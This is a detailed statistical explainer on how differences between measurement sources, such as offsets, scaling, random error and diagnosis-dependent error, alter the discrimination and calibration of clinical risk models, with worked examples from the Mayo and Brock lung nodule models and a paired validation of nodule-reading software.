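In any logistic model without interactions, an offset multiplies the odds by e^(coefficient × offset), so its effect can't be judged from its size in millimetres alone. A 2 mm offset multiplies the odds by 1.29 in the Mayo model, but by 2 in the invented model for the six nodule patients.

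A difference in scale changes the spread of the predictions. If every patient's measurement is 1.2 times as far from the average with a new source, the log-odds spread out by the same factor, and the calibration slope falls to 1/1.2, or 0.83. With a single input, the order of patients by predicted risk again stays the same.

A scale usually shifts the average too, because a program multiplies the whole measurement and not just its distance from the average. In the kidney example with an offset of 50 mL and a scale of 1.10, the new source's average was 150 mL higher, and the scale accounted for 100 mL of that.

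### Random error

Random error lowers the AUC because it lifts some healthy patients above some diseased ones. If the readings in each group follow a normal distribution, then:

AUC = Φ(difference between the group averages / √(variance in diseased + variance in healthy))

Suppose the averages of the diseased and healthy groups are 1.2 within-group SDs apart. The AUC is then Φ(1.2/√2), or 0.80, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If a new source adds random error with the same SD, the variance within each group doubles and the AUC falls to Φ(1.2/√4), or 0.73.

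Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, illustrated this with D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolved clots, in patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis. Noisier D-dimer values lowered the expected AUC. A constant error left the AUC unchanged if the error was the same in patients with and without a clot. They also found that the AUC becomes harder to predict as the differences between measurement methods become more complex, and that it can rise.

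How random error affects calibration depends on which source the developers used. The table continues the example above, with a precise source and a noisy one. Half the patients have the disease, and the last two columns describe patients whose reading is 2 SD above the healthy average.

| Developers' source | Clinic's source | AUC in the clinic | Calibration slope | Predicted risk | Share who have the disease |
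|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Precise | 0.80 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| Precise | Noisy | 0.73 | 0.5 | 84% | 70% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 0.73 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Noisy | Precise | 0.80 | 2 | 70% | 84% |

A high reading from a noisy source is often a moderate value with an upward error, so it is weaker evidence of disease than the same reading from a precise source. A model fitted to noisy readings has a smaller coefficient, which accounts for this. It separates patients less well, but its predicted risks are accurate as long as the clinic's readings are equally noisy. If the clinic's readings are more or less noisy than that, the coefficient is wrong. Luijken and colleagues simulated a million patients and found that the calibration slope stayed at 1 when they refitted a model to increasingly noisy readings, but not when they kept the original coefficients and changed only the readings.

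If both groups have the same spread, a short formula gives the slope for a model with one input:

calibration slope = scale × variance of X / variance of W

X is a single reading from the developers' source, W is a reading from the new one, and both variances are within groups. For the kidney sources, if the variances in the earlier example apply within each group, the slope is 1.10 × 49,025 / 57,425, or 0.94. Suppose the odds of disease double with every extra 200 mL. The AUC formula then gives 0.71 for both sources, so neither the AUC nor the slope indicates much of a problem. But a patient whose volume averages 1,000 mL on the developers' source averages 1,150 mL on the new one. This multiplies the predicted odds by 2^0.75, or 1.7, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 30%.

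### The 2019 simulations

Luijken and colleagues tested 432 combinations of measurement differences. They simulated each combination 10,000 times, each time with 2,000 patients for the developers and 2,000 for the clinic. The developers' readings usually had only random error, with an SD of 0.5, 1 or 2. The clinic's readings could have random error with any of the same SDs, combined with a scale of 0.5, 1 or 2 and an offset of 0 or 0.25. These settings gave 54 combinations for a model with one input. Another 324 covered models with two inputs, and the remaining 54 covered random error that differed between diseased and healthy patients.

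The table gives the results for one input. Average calibration is the correction to the log-odds that would make the average predicted risk right, so a negative value means the predicted risks are too high.

| Clinic's random error compared with the developers' | Scale | AUC, developers | AUC, clinic | Calibration slope | Average calibration with an offset of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.590 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
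| Larger | 1 | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| Larger | 2 | 0.745 | 0.726 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.635 | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.96 | −0.15 |
| Smaller | 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.681 | 3.15 | −0.08 |
| Smaller | 1 | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 | −0.08 |
| Smaller | 2 | 0.655 | 0.781 | 2.16 | −0.09 |

Without an offset, average calibration stayed within 0.001 of zero in every row. Adding the offset changed it but had almost no effect on the AUC or the slope. An average calibration of −0.22 means the predicted odds are about 25% too high. The offset did the least harm to models built on the noisiest readings, because those models have the smallest coefficients.

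More precise readings improved the AUC from 0.655 to 0.745 and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, from 0.230 to 0.220. But the calibration slope rose to about 3.1, which means the model predicted much too low a risk for high-risk patients. A validator who looked only at the AUC and Brier score would approve the model. This could happen when a hospital validates a model on data from a clinical trial, where staff often measure more carefully than in routine care.

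Each row averages several levels of random error. Applying the AUC and slope formulas to the simulated population separates the three levels behind the second row:

| SD of random error, developers | SD of random error, clinic | AUC, developers | AUC, clinic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

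The averages of these rows match the published 0.745, 0.655 and 0.38. If the developers and the clinic swap sources, the three slopes become 1.8, 2.7 and 4.8, which average 3.1.

These errors are very large for organ volumes. SDs of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to ICCs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 between repeated readings. Some pairs of readers disagree this much when measuring brain tumours after surgery, but kidney volumes often have ICCs near 0.99. If a new source lowered the ICC from 0.99 to 0.95 in the same simulated population, the formulas would give a slope of 0.95 and a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.79. An offset is therefore often a bigger problem than random error for a well-measured organ.

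Random error left average calibration unchanged partly because half the simulated patients had the disease. In the example with groups 1.2 SD apart, if only 10% of patients have the disease and the clinic's source adds random error with an SD of 1, the average predicted risk rises to about 13%. The extra error raises readings as often as it lowers them, but a low predicted risk can rise further than it can fall. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* reports a similar effect in simulated survival models, where noisier readings lowered the ratio of observed to expected events to slightly below 1.

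A slope below 1 can easily mislead a validator because overfitting also produces one. A model is overfitted when its coefficients partly reflect chance patterns in the developers' data, and statisticians often guard against this by shrinking the coefficients towards zero. According to an early account of the simulations in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018* (2018), a collection of conference abstracts, shrinkage could make the effect of a measurement difference better or worse. This makes sense because smaller coefficients suit noisier readings but make predictions even more timid when readings become more precise. The developers' data contain no information about whether a future clinic's readings will be noisier or more precise.

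The simulations also assume that the true relationship is a straight line on the log-odds scale, that errors follow a normal distribution and that their sizes are known. A validator has only estimates of those sizes from an agreement study. Real errors may also grow with the size of the organ, and a program that usually works well may occasionally miss half a kidney, which an SD describes poorly.

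### A clinic that mixes two sources

The calculations so far assume that the clinic uses one source for everyone. A hospital with two scanners may run a different program on each. Suppose the diseased and healthy groups are again 1.2 SD apart, but a random half of all patients get readings from a source that is 1 SD higher than the other. The AUC compares pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and there are now three types of pair:

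| Sources used for the pair | Share of pairs | Gap between the averages | AUC for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same source for both | 1/2 | 1.2 SD | 0.80 |
| The higher source for the diseased patient only | 1/4 | 2.2 SD | 0.94 |
| The higher source for the healthy patient only | 1/4 | 0.2 SD | 0.56 |

The weighted average is 0.775. An offset lowers the AUC when it applies to only some patients, because it then acts like random error, but it would have no effect if it applied to everyone. Calculating the AUC separately for each source would give 0.80 for both and reveal the cause.

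Mixing sources can also hide poor calibration. If one program reads half an SD higher than the developers' source and the other reads half an SD lower, a patient whose predicted risk should be 50% gets 65% from one and 35% from the other. When half the patients have the disease, these errors cancel and the average predicted risk looks right. The validator has to check calibration for each source as well.

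de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, combined 11 studies of suspected deep vein thrombosis, with 10,014 patients. The studies measured D-dimer by different methods, and the combined data recorded only whether the result was abnormal. A model without D-dimer had an average AUC of 0.68 when tested on studies left out of the fitting. Models with D-dimer and a few other additions reached 0.81.

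Calibration remained unreliable. For the model with the lowest average error, average calibration in a new study was expected to range from −1.47 to 1.35, so the predicted odds could be about four times too high or too low. de Jong and colleagues link the variation in D-dimer's coefficient to the mixture of methods and the detail lost by using a yes-or-no result. However, the range was almost as wide without D-dimer (−1.22 to 1.27), so much of it must come from other differences between the studies.

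### When the error depends on the diagnosis

If only diseased patients get readings from the higher source, every pair is of the second type and the AUC rises to 0.94. This could happen if a local hospital measures everyone but sends its most suspicious cases to a cancer centre, where a program gives higher readings that replace the originals. If only healthy patients get the higher readings, the AUC falls to 0.56.

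The gain in AUC is false because the model's predictions partly depend on which program measured the patient. Developers who fit a model to these data get a coefficient of 2.2 per SD instead of 1.2. When a clinic measures everyone with one program, the AUC returns to 0.80 and the calibration slope is 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. Testing the model on more patients from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the same referral pattern would produce the same gain.

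An error can also depend on the diagnosis without moving either group's average. Luijken and colleagues simulated four cases in which only the random error differed between the groups:

| Where the random error differed | Readings of diseased patients | AUC, developers | AUC, clinic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' data | More precise | 0.730 | 0.707 | 0.78 |
| Developers' data | Less precise | 0.655 | 0.707 | 1.86 |
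| Clinic | More precise | 0.706 | 0.730 | 1.29 |
| Clinic | Less precise | 0.706 | 0.655 | 0.55 |

The AUC improved in two of the four cases, but the slope was wrong in all of them. The model itself could cause the third case. Luijken and colleagues give the example of a model built on patient-reported weights. Once doctors know that weight matters, they may weigh the patients they suspect of having the disease and accept the reported weight from everyone else. Similarly, a radiologist might measure a worrying nodule three times and a harmless-looking one once.

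### Models with several inputs

When a logistic model has several inputs, an offset in one of them still adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so the order stays the same. A scale can now change the order, because it gives one input more weight relative to the others. Take two 60-year-olds who have smoked, have never had cancer and have a nodule in a lower lobe. The Mayo model gives these risks if a new program reads every diameter 20% too large:

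| Patient | Diameter | Risk | Diameter, new program | Risk, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth nodule | 20 mm | 24% | 24 mm | 34.7% |
| Spiky nodule | 13 mm | 27% | 15.6 mm | 34.0% |

The second patient starts with the higher risk because the nodule's spiky edge adds 1.04 to the log-odds. The larger diameters raise the first patient's log-odds by 0.51 and the second's by only 0.33, which is enough to make the first patient's risk higher.

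A model's other inputs can also reduce the effect of a measurement difference. In the 2019 simulations, measurement differences harmed models with one input the most, and models with two inputs did better when one input still came from its original source. The correlation between the two inputs made little difference, but the simulations kept it the same in the developers' data and the clinic's.

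A test on real patients found smaller effects on the AUC than the simulations did. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) fitted and tested models on the same patients, changing only how one input was measured. Their largest imaging example was a model for ovarian cancer, with 12 inputs and data from 5,914 women. The results below are for models given a different measurement from the one used to fit them.

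| Measurement used to fit the model | Measurement used to test it | Change in AUC | Calibration slope | Average calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest diameter of the tumour | Mean of three diameters | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Largest diameter of the tumour's solid part | Mean of three diameters | 0.000 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Diameter of the solid part, capped at 50 mm | The same diameter without the cap | −0.009 | 0.71 | −0.44 |

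Switching to the mean reduced the measured size of the whole tumour by 13 mm on average and that of its solid part by only 5 mm. The 5 mm difference affected average calibration more because the solid part is more strongly associated with cancer. Both effects were small, and the effect of the whole-tumour difference could be due to chance.

Omitting the 50 mm cap did much more harm, although the diameters themselves were the same. The developers had treated every solid part over 50 mm as 50 mm, so any size beyond that did not change the predicted risk. Without the cap, the model multiplied its coefficient by diameters larger than any used to develop it, and its predicted odds were on average about 55% too high, although the AUC fell by less than 0.01.

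The AUC changed most in a pregnancy model that used a hormone's level. It fell by 0.08 when a version fitted to blood levels was given urine levels, and rose by 0.08 in the reverse case. The slopes were 0.50 and 1.67, respectively. The dataset had only 75 patients, and the 95% interval for the first slope ran from 0.22 to 0.91.

### Decision trees and neural networks

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a nodule is at least 11 mm across, and gives the same risk to everyone with the same answers. An offset therefore has no effect on most patients and a large effect on those it carries past a cut-off. Suppose a tree with that single question gives a risk of 10% below 11 mm and 60% from 11 mm up. These are the six patients from the earlier example, with source B again reading 2 mm higher than source A:

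| Patient | Cancer | Source A | Tree's risk | Source B | Tree's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 6 mm | 10% | 8 mm | 10% |
| 2 | No | 8 mm | 10% | 10 mm | 10% |
| 3 | No | 10 mm | 10% | 12 mm | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 12 mm | 60% | 14 mm | 60% |
| 5 | No | 14 mm | 60% | 16 mm | 60% |
| 6 | Yes | 18 mm | 60% | 20 mm | 60% |

Only patient 3's risk changes, but it rises sixfold. That patient now ties with both cancer patients, and the AUC drops from 0.875 to 0.75. The logistic model kept an AUC of 0.875 with the same offset. Models that average hundreds of trees, such as random forests, have smaller jumps in predicted risk because their cut-offs are spread out, but an offset can still change how patients rank.

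In a neural network, an offset can reverse the order of two patients outright. Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in proportion to it. Imagine a small network whose score is the number of millimetres by which a nodule exceeds 10 mm, plus a second input that describes its texture:

| Patient | Diameter | Texture | Score | Diameter with a 2 mm offset | Score |
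|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 mm | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11 mm | 2.5 |
| B | 11 mm | 0 | 1 | 13 mm | 3 |

The offset adds 2 to patient B's score but only 1 to patient A's, because patient A's nodule starts below the threshold and half of the offset is used up in reaching it. A real network combines thousands of such units, so no single coefficient gives the effect of an offset. Luijken and colleagues (2020) tested only logistic models and identified more flexible ones as a subject for further research.

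A validator can estimate the effect by applying the offset, scale and extra random error from the agreement study to past patients' inputs, then running the unchanged model again. This method works for any model that takes measured inputs, but it can't remove random error. If the new source is more precise than the old one, the validator needs actual readings from it.

Retraining a network on the new source's measurements makes it harder to isolate the effect of the measurement difference, because training involves chance. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compared repeated training runs without changing the measurements. Individual patients' predicted risks varied more between runs for neural networks than for logistic regression, and the resulting changes in decisions were concentrated near the treatment threshold. When two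 networks trained on different sources disagree about a patient, some of the disagreement may therefore come from chance in training rather than from measurement. Training several networks on each source would show how much predictions vary by chance.

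## Running an unchanged risk model on measurements from new software

Predictions from an agreement study assume that measurement errors follow a simple pattern. A paired test checks the effect on real patients by running the same formula twice for each patient, once with each source's readings, and comparing both sets of predicted risks with the diagnoses.

The Brock model of lung nodule malignancy suits this test because its formula is public and most of its inputs come from the scan. McWilliams and colleagues developed it with data from PanCan, a Canadian screening study, and published it in 2013. The British Thoracic Society includes it in its online *PN Risk Calculator*, where a doctor can enter measurements from either a radiologist or a program.

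### The formula and one patient

*External validation and recalibration of the Brock model* (Winter, Aberle and Hsu, 2019) gives the coefficients of the full version. As in the Mayo model, the terms add up to L, and the risk is e^L / (1 + e^L). The last two columns apply the formula to a 70-year-old woman with one ground-glass nodule.

| Input | Term | Patient | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
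| Constant | −6.7892 | | −6.789 |
| Age | 0.0287 × (age − 62) | 70 | 0.230 |
| Sex | 0.6011 if female | Female | 0.601 |
| Family history of lung cancer | 0.2961 if yes | Yes | 0.296 |
| Emphysema | 0.2953 if yes | Yes | 0.295 |
| Nodule type | 0.377 if part-solid, −0.1276 if ground-glass, 0 if solid | Ground-glass | −0.128 |
| Upper lobe | 0.6581 if yes | No | 0 |
| Nodule count | −0.0824 × (count − 4) | 1 | 0.247 |
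| Spiculation | 0.7729 if yes | No | 0 |
| Diameter in mm | −5.3854 × ((diameter/10)^−0.5 − 1.58113883) | 8 mm | 2.494 |
| L | | | −2.754 |

The formula gives her a risk of 6.0%, the same figure that Long and colleagues report. For two other patients, they report risks of 62% and 26%, and the formula gives 61.8% and 26.9%, so the coefficients look right.

A check like this takes a few minutes and can catch a mistake that the AUC would not reveal. The main text of the paper by Winter and colleagues has a plus sign before 1.58113883, but a footnote has the correct minus sign. Using the plus sign would lower every patient's L by 17 and this woman's risk to less than one in 100 million.

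The table below changes one or two of her readings and leaves everything else alone.

| Changed reading | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| Diameter of 6.5 mm | 3.2% |
| Diameter of 9.5 mm | 9.5% |
| Four nodules | 4.7% |
| Ten nodules | 2.9% |
| Diameter of 9.5 mm and four nodules | 7.6% |
| Part-solid instead of ground-glass | 9.5% |
| Spiky edge | 12.1% |

An error of 1.5 mm is within the usual range of disagreement between readers measuring hazy nodules, yet it can halve her predicted risk or raise it by more than half. The model is most sensitive to errors in small nodules. One extra millimetre multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by 1.67 for a 6 mm nodule but by only 1.10 for a 20 mm one. (In the Mayo model the multiplier is 1.14 at any size.) A program that measures every nodule 1 mm too large can therefore change how patients rank by predicted risk, as well as the predictions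 themselves.

### Four ways to measure the diameter

The Brock model uses the longest diameter, but many programs report an average. In *Malignancy risk estimation of screen-detected nodules at baseline CT*, van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of this difference in 613 people from a Danish screening trial, 64 of whom had cancer. They kept the formula the same and changed only the diameter.

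| Diameter | Median, cancers | Median, benign nodules | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest, measured by hand | Not given | Not given | 0.869 |
| Longest, from a software outline | 13.9 mm | 6.1 mm | 0.874 |
| Mean of the longest and the one at right angles | 12.1 mm | 5.4 mm | 0.879 |
| Diameter of a sphere fitted to the nodule | 10.2 mm | 4.9 mm | 0.880 |

The AUC hardly changed, but the predicted risks must have fallen. Entering 10.2 mm instead of 13.9 mm divides the predicted odds by 2.1, and entering 4.9 mm instead of 6.1 mm divides them by 2.2. Because the odds fall by about the same factor in both groups, the ranking of nodules by risk barely changes. One benign nodule in the study measured 7.8, 6.3 or 5.3 mm depending on the definition. If the 70-year-old's nodule had those dimensions, her predicted risk would be 5.6%, 2.9% or 1.6%.

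The choice between diameter and volume has a much more visible effect at a fixed cut-off. In *Performance of volume and diameter thresholds in malignancy prediction of solid nodules*, 1,855 screening participants had a nodule at least 8 mm across, but only 511 had one of at least 300 mm³, the volume of a sphere 8.3 mm across. Specificity was 71% with the diameter rule and 94% with the volume rule. When referral for definitive assessment also required a Brock score of at least 10%, specificity rose to 94% with the diameter rule and 97% with the volume rule. The score's other inputs removed most of the diameter rule's false positives.

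### The 2026 comparison in 478 trial participants

Long and colleagues tested qCT, a program made by Qure.ai, on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial in heavy smokers. They selected 299 participants with lung cancer and 299 with benign nodules. They used a random 100 of these to set the program's detection threshold and excluded 20 others because of missing data or failed processing, leaving 478 patients, half of them with cancer.

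Both scores used the trial's records for age, sex, family history and emphysema. The standard score used nodule readings from the trial's radiologists, while the software score used readings from qCT. When a patient had several nodules, the highest score counted.

The AUC was 0.76 with the radiologists' readings and 0.72 with the software's (p = 0.053). The software score was also higher on average, at 18.8% instead of 14.4% in patients with cancer and 7.4% instead of 4.3% in the others. This raised sensitivity and lowered specificity at every threshold:

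| Threshold | Sensitivity, radiologists | Sensitivity, software | Specificity, radiologists | Specificity, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| 5% | 57% | 69% | 82% | 65% |
| 10% | 40% | 53% | 90% | 77% |

A clinic can make any score more sensitive by lowering the threshold, which weakens Long and colleagues' suggestion that the software's higher sensitivity could complement a doctor's assessment. With the radiologists' readings, a threshold of 2% gave a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 63%. With the software's measurements, a similar specificity required a threshold of 5%, where sensitivity was only 69%. The radiologists' score at 5% also had higher sensitivity and specificity than the software score at 10%.

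The paired counts at 5% give the number of patients whose management might change:

| Patients | Both scores 5% or more | Only the software score | Only the radiologists' score | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 with cancer | 121 | 43 | 15 | 60 |
| 239 without | 27 | 56 | 16 | 140 |

In all, 130 patients crossed the risk threshold, 99 of them upwards. Of the 130, 58 had cancer, but comparing the two sensitivities alone would give a count of only 28.

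### Why more nodules can raise a patient's score

The software found 1,638 nodules in these patients, compared with 821 in the trial's records. Each additional nodule lowers the predicted odds of cancer for every other nodule by 8%, because in the PanCan data a nodule was less likely to be cancer if the patient had many. But each additional nodule could also have the patient's highest score.

Suppose the radiologist reports only the 70-year-old's 8 mm nodule, and the software adds three more:

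| Nodule | Risk if it were the only one | Risk with four nodules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm, ground-glass, lower lobe | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| 7 mm, solid, upper lobe | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| 5 mm, solid, lower lobe | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 5 mm, solid, lower lobe | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Her score rises from 6.0% to 6.7%, although the original nodule's score has fallen. Her score would rise just as much if the 7 mm nodule were really a blood vessel. If the software had added three 5 mm nodules instead, her score would have dropped to 4.7%, below the 5% threshold.

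The drop can matter for patients who have cancer. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* describes 130 patients whose nodules preceded a lung cancer diagnosis. The Brock score was below 10% in 51 of them, and 63% of those had ten or more nodules, compared with 30% of the rest. The patients with low scores also had smaller nodules, so the nodule count explains only part of the difference in scores.

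Long and colleagues think that the extra nodules probably contributed to both the higher sensitivity and the lower specificity. One of their results weakens this explanation. They had capped the count at the ten largest nodules, and lowering the cap did not change the program's performance. If small extra findings had caused the false alarms, a lower cap should have prevented many of them. The cause may instead be a few large extra findings, or how the software read the nodules that radiologists had also reported.

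Neither count is clearly the right input for the model. The PanCan data contain 7,008 nodules in 1,871 people, or 3.7 each. Winter and colleagues had 7,879 nodules from 5,018 participants in the American trial, or 1.6 each. The software's 3.4 per patient is numerically closer to the PanCan figure, but the two are hard to compare because Long and colleagues excluded nodules under 4 mm, and the average PanCan nodule measured only 4.1 mm.

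The radiologists' lower counts may also have raised the predictions in an ordinary validation, in which Winter and colleagues ran the unchanged formula on the American nodules. The predicted odds were about 1.7 times too high, an error of 0.54 in the log-odds. The average nodule came from a scan with 2.4 nodules, compared with 6.2 in PanCan, and that difference alone adds 0.31 to the predicted log-odds. If the difference came entirely from how people counted, it would explain more than half of the error, but the two populations also differed in other ways.

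### How the design affects the result

An earlier test of qCT helps narrow down what the program may have read differently. *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization* (Paramasamy, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of version 1.1 on 263 CT scans from a Dutch hospital with radiologists' readings.

That version reports a nodule's average diameter. Long and colleagues also list mean diameter among the program's outputs, but they use the long axis for their 4 mm cut-off and do not specify which diameter went into the formula. If it was the mean, the software scores should have been lower than the standard ones. They were higher, so in that case something else must have raised them.

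Errors in the other nodule readings are a plausible cause. In the Dutch scans, the program labelled 24 of 141 smooth nodules as spiky, and each such error multiplies the predicted odds by 2.2. It also classified only 16 of 42 part-solid nodules correctly. The limits of agreement between its diameters and the radiologists' average diameters were −1.95 to 2.90 mm, wide enough to move many small nodules across a threshold.

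Long and colleagues gave 15 patients a software score of zero. The program had labelled all the nodules as calcified in six of these patients, measured the nodules at under 4 mm in five, and found no nodules in four. The trial's records list an uncalcified nodule of more than 4 mm for each of the 15. Scoring these patients zero treats a failed reading as strong evidence against cancer, but all six whose nodules the program labelled as calcified had cancer.

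A patient with cancer and a score of zero ranks below almost every patient without cancer. If those six had ranked like the other patients with cancer, the software's AUC would have been about 0.736 instead of 0.718, closing about two fifths of the gap. The zeros still belong in the main analysis if the clinic would treat such patients as low risk. If a radiologist would step in, the validator should test the program and radiologist together. Either way, a second analysis without the 15 patients would show how much they affect the result.

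Nobody checked which of the extra nodules were real. In the Dutch study, 72 of the program's 221 findings were false, including blood vessels and a lymph node. The program also found 12 real nodules that the study's first reader had missed. At the same error rate, about 1,100 of the 1,638 findings in the American scans would be real, still more than the radiologists recorded. This estimate is rough because the detection threshold and the patients differed.

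This gap is more serious because the trial's records link each cancer to a patient rather than to a particular nodule. If the software gave a blood vessel a score of 8% in a patient whose cancer was elsewhere in the lung, the result would count as a correct detection. A radiologist who does not know the diagnoses could review the extra findings, and the validator could then recalculate the scores using only the confirmed nodules.

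Including as many patients with cancer as without lets a small study estimate sensitivity precisely. It does not bias sensitivity, specificity or AUC if each group resembles the patients a clinic would see. But it makes a positive result look far more reliable than it would be in screening, so the finding that 66% of patients with a software score of at least 5% had cancer would not hold there.

Winter and colleagues counted 194 people with cancer among the 5,018 in their analysis, or 3.9%. Applying the sensitivities and specificities at the 5% threshold to 1,000 such people gives:

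| | Radiologists' readings | Software readings |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers at or above 5%, out of 39 | 22 | 27 |
| People without cancer at or above 5%, out of 961 | 173 | 334 |
| Share of positive results that are cancer | 11% | 7% |

The software would pick up about five more cancers at the cost of about 160 more false alarms.

Researchers cannot check calibration directly in a sample where they chose how many patients have cancer. Weighting the average scores to a cancer rate of 3.9% gives a rough estimate of it. With that weighting, the model would predict an average risk of 4.7% from the radiologists' readings and 7.9% from the software's, which is about twice the actual rate.

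**The vendor's role.** Qure.ai funded the study and employed three of its six authors, who did the formal analysis. Two of the three also co-authored the Dutch validation. The program analysed the 478 scans without access to the diagnoses, and its AUC was lower than the radiologists', so there is no obvious sign that the company's involvement biased the main result in its favour. The company could still have influenced less visible choices, such as how to handle failed readings and which advantages to emphasise. An independent team could check those choices if it had each patient's two sets of readings.

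### What p = 0.053 means

Long and colleagues compared the AUCs with DeLong's paired test. For each patient, it calculates the share of patients in the other diagnostic group whom the score puts in the right order. It does this for both sources and takes the difference. In the invented example below, a new program has measured the six nodules from the earlier example:

| Patient | Cancer | Source A | New program | Share in the right order, source A | Share, new program | Difference |
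|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 6 mm | 7 mm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 8 mm | 9 mm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 10 mm | 12 mm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 12 mm | 11 mm | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | No | 14 mm | 13 mm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | 18 mm | 18 mm | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average share in either diagnostic group is the AUC, which is 0.875 for source A and 0.75 for the new program. The uncertainty comes from how much the differences vary within each group:

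variance of the AUC difference = variance in patients with cancer / their number + variance in patients without cancer / their number

The variance of the difference here is 0.03125/2 + 0.0625/4, or 0.03125, which gives a standard error of 0.18. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because patients whom both sources rank equally well add nothing to the difference, however hard they are to diagnose.

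In the 478 patients, the AUCs before rounding were 0.764 and 0.718. Their difference of 0.046 (p = 0.053) implies a standard error of about 0.024. If the two AUCs had come from separate groups of patients, the standard error would have been about 0.033, and the study would have needed nearly twice as many patients for the same precision.

Comparing the software's AUC with a published one would be even less reliable. Winter and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.905 for the same formula, using radiologists' readings from the same trial. They scored nodules instead of patients, and the cancers in their study were easier to recognise, with an average score of 32% compared with 14.4% in the 2026 study. This difference between the two studies is three times as large as the one between radiologists and software.

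A p-value above 0.05 does not mean that the two sources perform equally well. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it. A small or noisy study can easily miss a real loss. In the 2026 study, the 95% confidence interval for the loss in AUC runs from about −0.001 to 0.093, so the data are consistent with both almost no loss and a large one.

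To show that two measurement sources are equivalent, a validator first has to set upper and lower limits within which a difference would be too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference lies above the upper limit, and the other whether it lies below the lower limit. If both possibilities are rejected at the 5% level, the validator can conclude that the sources are equivalent within those limits. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the limits gives the same answer.

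With limits of ±0.05, the 2026 study fails this test because the 90% interval for the loss, about 0.007 to 0.085, extends past 0.05. The interval also excludes zero, which suggests that the loss is real, though its size is uncertain.

A validator who is concerned only about a loss in AUC can use a non-inferiority test, which has a single limit. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* explains that this test starts by assuming the new diagnostic test's AUC is worse by at least a chosen margin, which the study then has to reject. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams* used a margin of 0.05. With this margin, a study like that of Long and colleagues would need about 670 patients for an 80% chance of passing if the software were truly as good as the radiologists, and about 1,860 if its true AUC were 0.02 lower.

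Many imaging studies set no equivalence margin. *WFUMB-Recommended Versus Manufacturer-Optimized Protocols for Ultrasound-Guided Attenuation Parameter in Hepatic Steatosis Assessment* compares two ways of measuring liver fat and finds no significant difference in AUC. The researchers acknowledge in the discussion that they set no equivalence margin and did not test for equivalence.

### Paired results at the threshold

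Even a convincing result for the AUC would not settle what happens at the 5% threshold. For sensitivity, only the patients with cancer whom the two scores put on different sides matter. If b patients are positive on the new source alone, c on the old source alone, and n is the number with cancer:

change in sensitivity = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 43, c = 15 and n = 239, sensitivity rises by 11.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.6 to 17.8). The same calculation in the 239 patients without cancer shows that specificity falls by 16.7 points (10.1 to 23.4). Both intervals exclude zero, although the difference in AUC was not significant. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* treated a loss of more than 10 points in sensitivity as unacceptable. If a clinic applied the same limit to specificity, the software would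 fail, because even the smallest loss in the interval, 10.1 points, exceeds that limit.

A report of a paired test could set out its results like this, with the 2026 figures as an example:

| Result | Change from radiologists to software |
|---|---|
| AUC | −0.046 (95% interval about −0.093 to 0.001) |
| Sensitivity at 5% | +11.7 points (5.6 to 17.8) |
| Specificity at 5% | −16.7 points (−23.4 to −10.1) |
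| Patients with cancer who crossed 5% | 43 up, 15 down |
| Patients without cancer who crossed 5% | 56 up, 16 down |
| Average predicted risk, patients with cancer | +4.4 points |
| Average predicted risk, patients without cancer | +3.1 points |
| Patients with no usable software reading | 15 |

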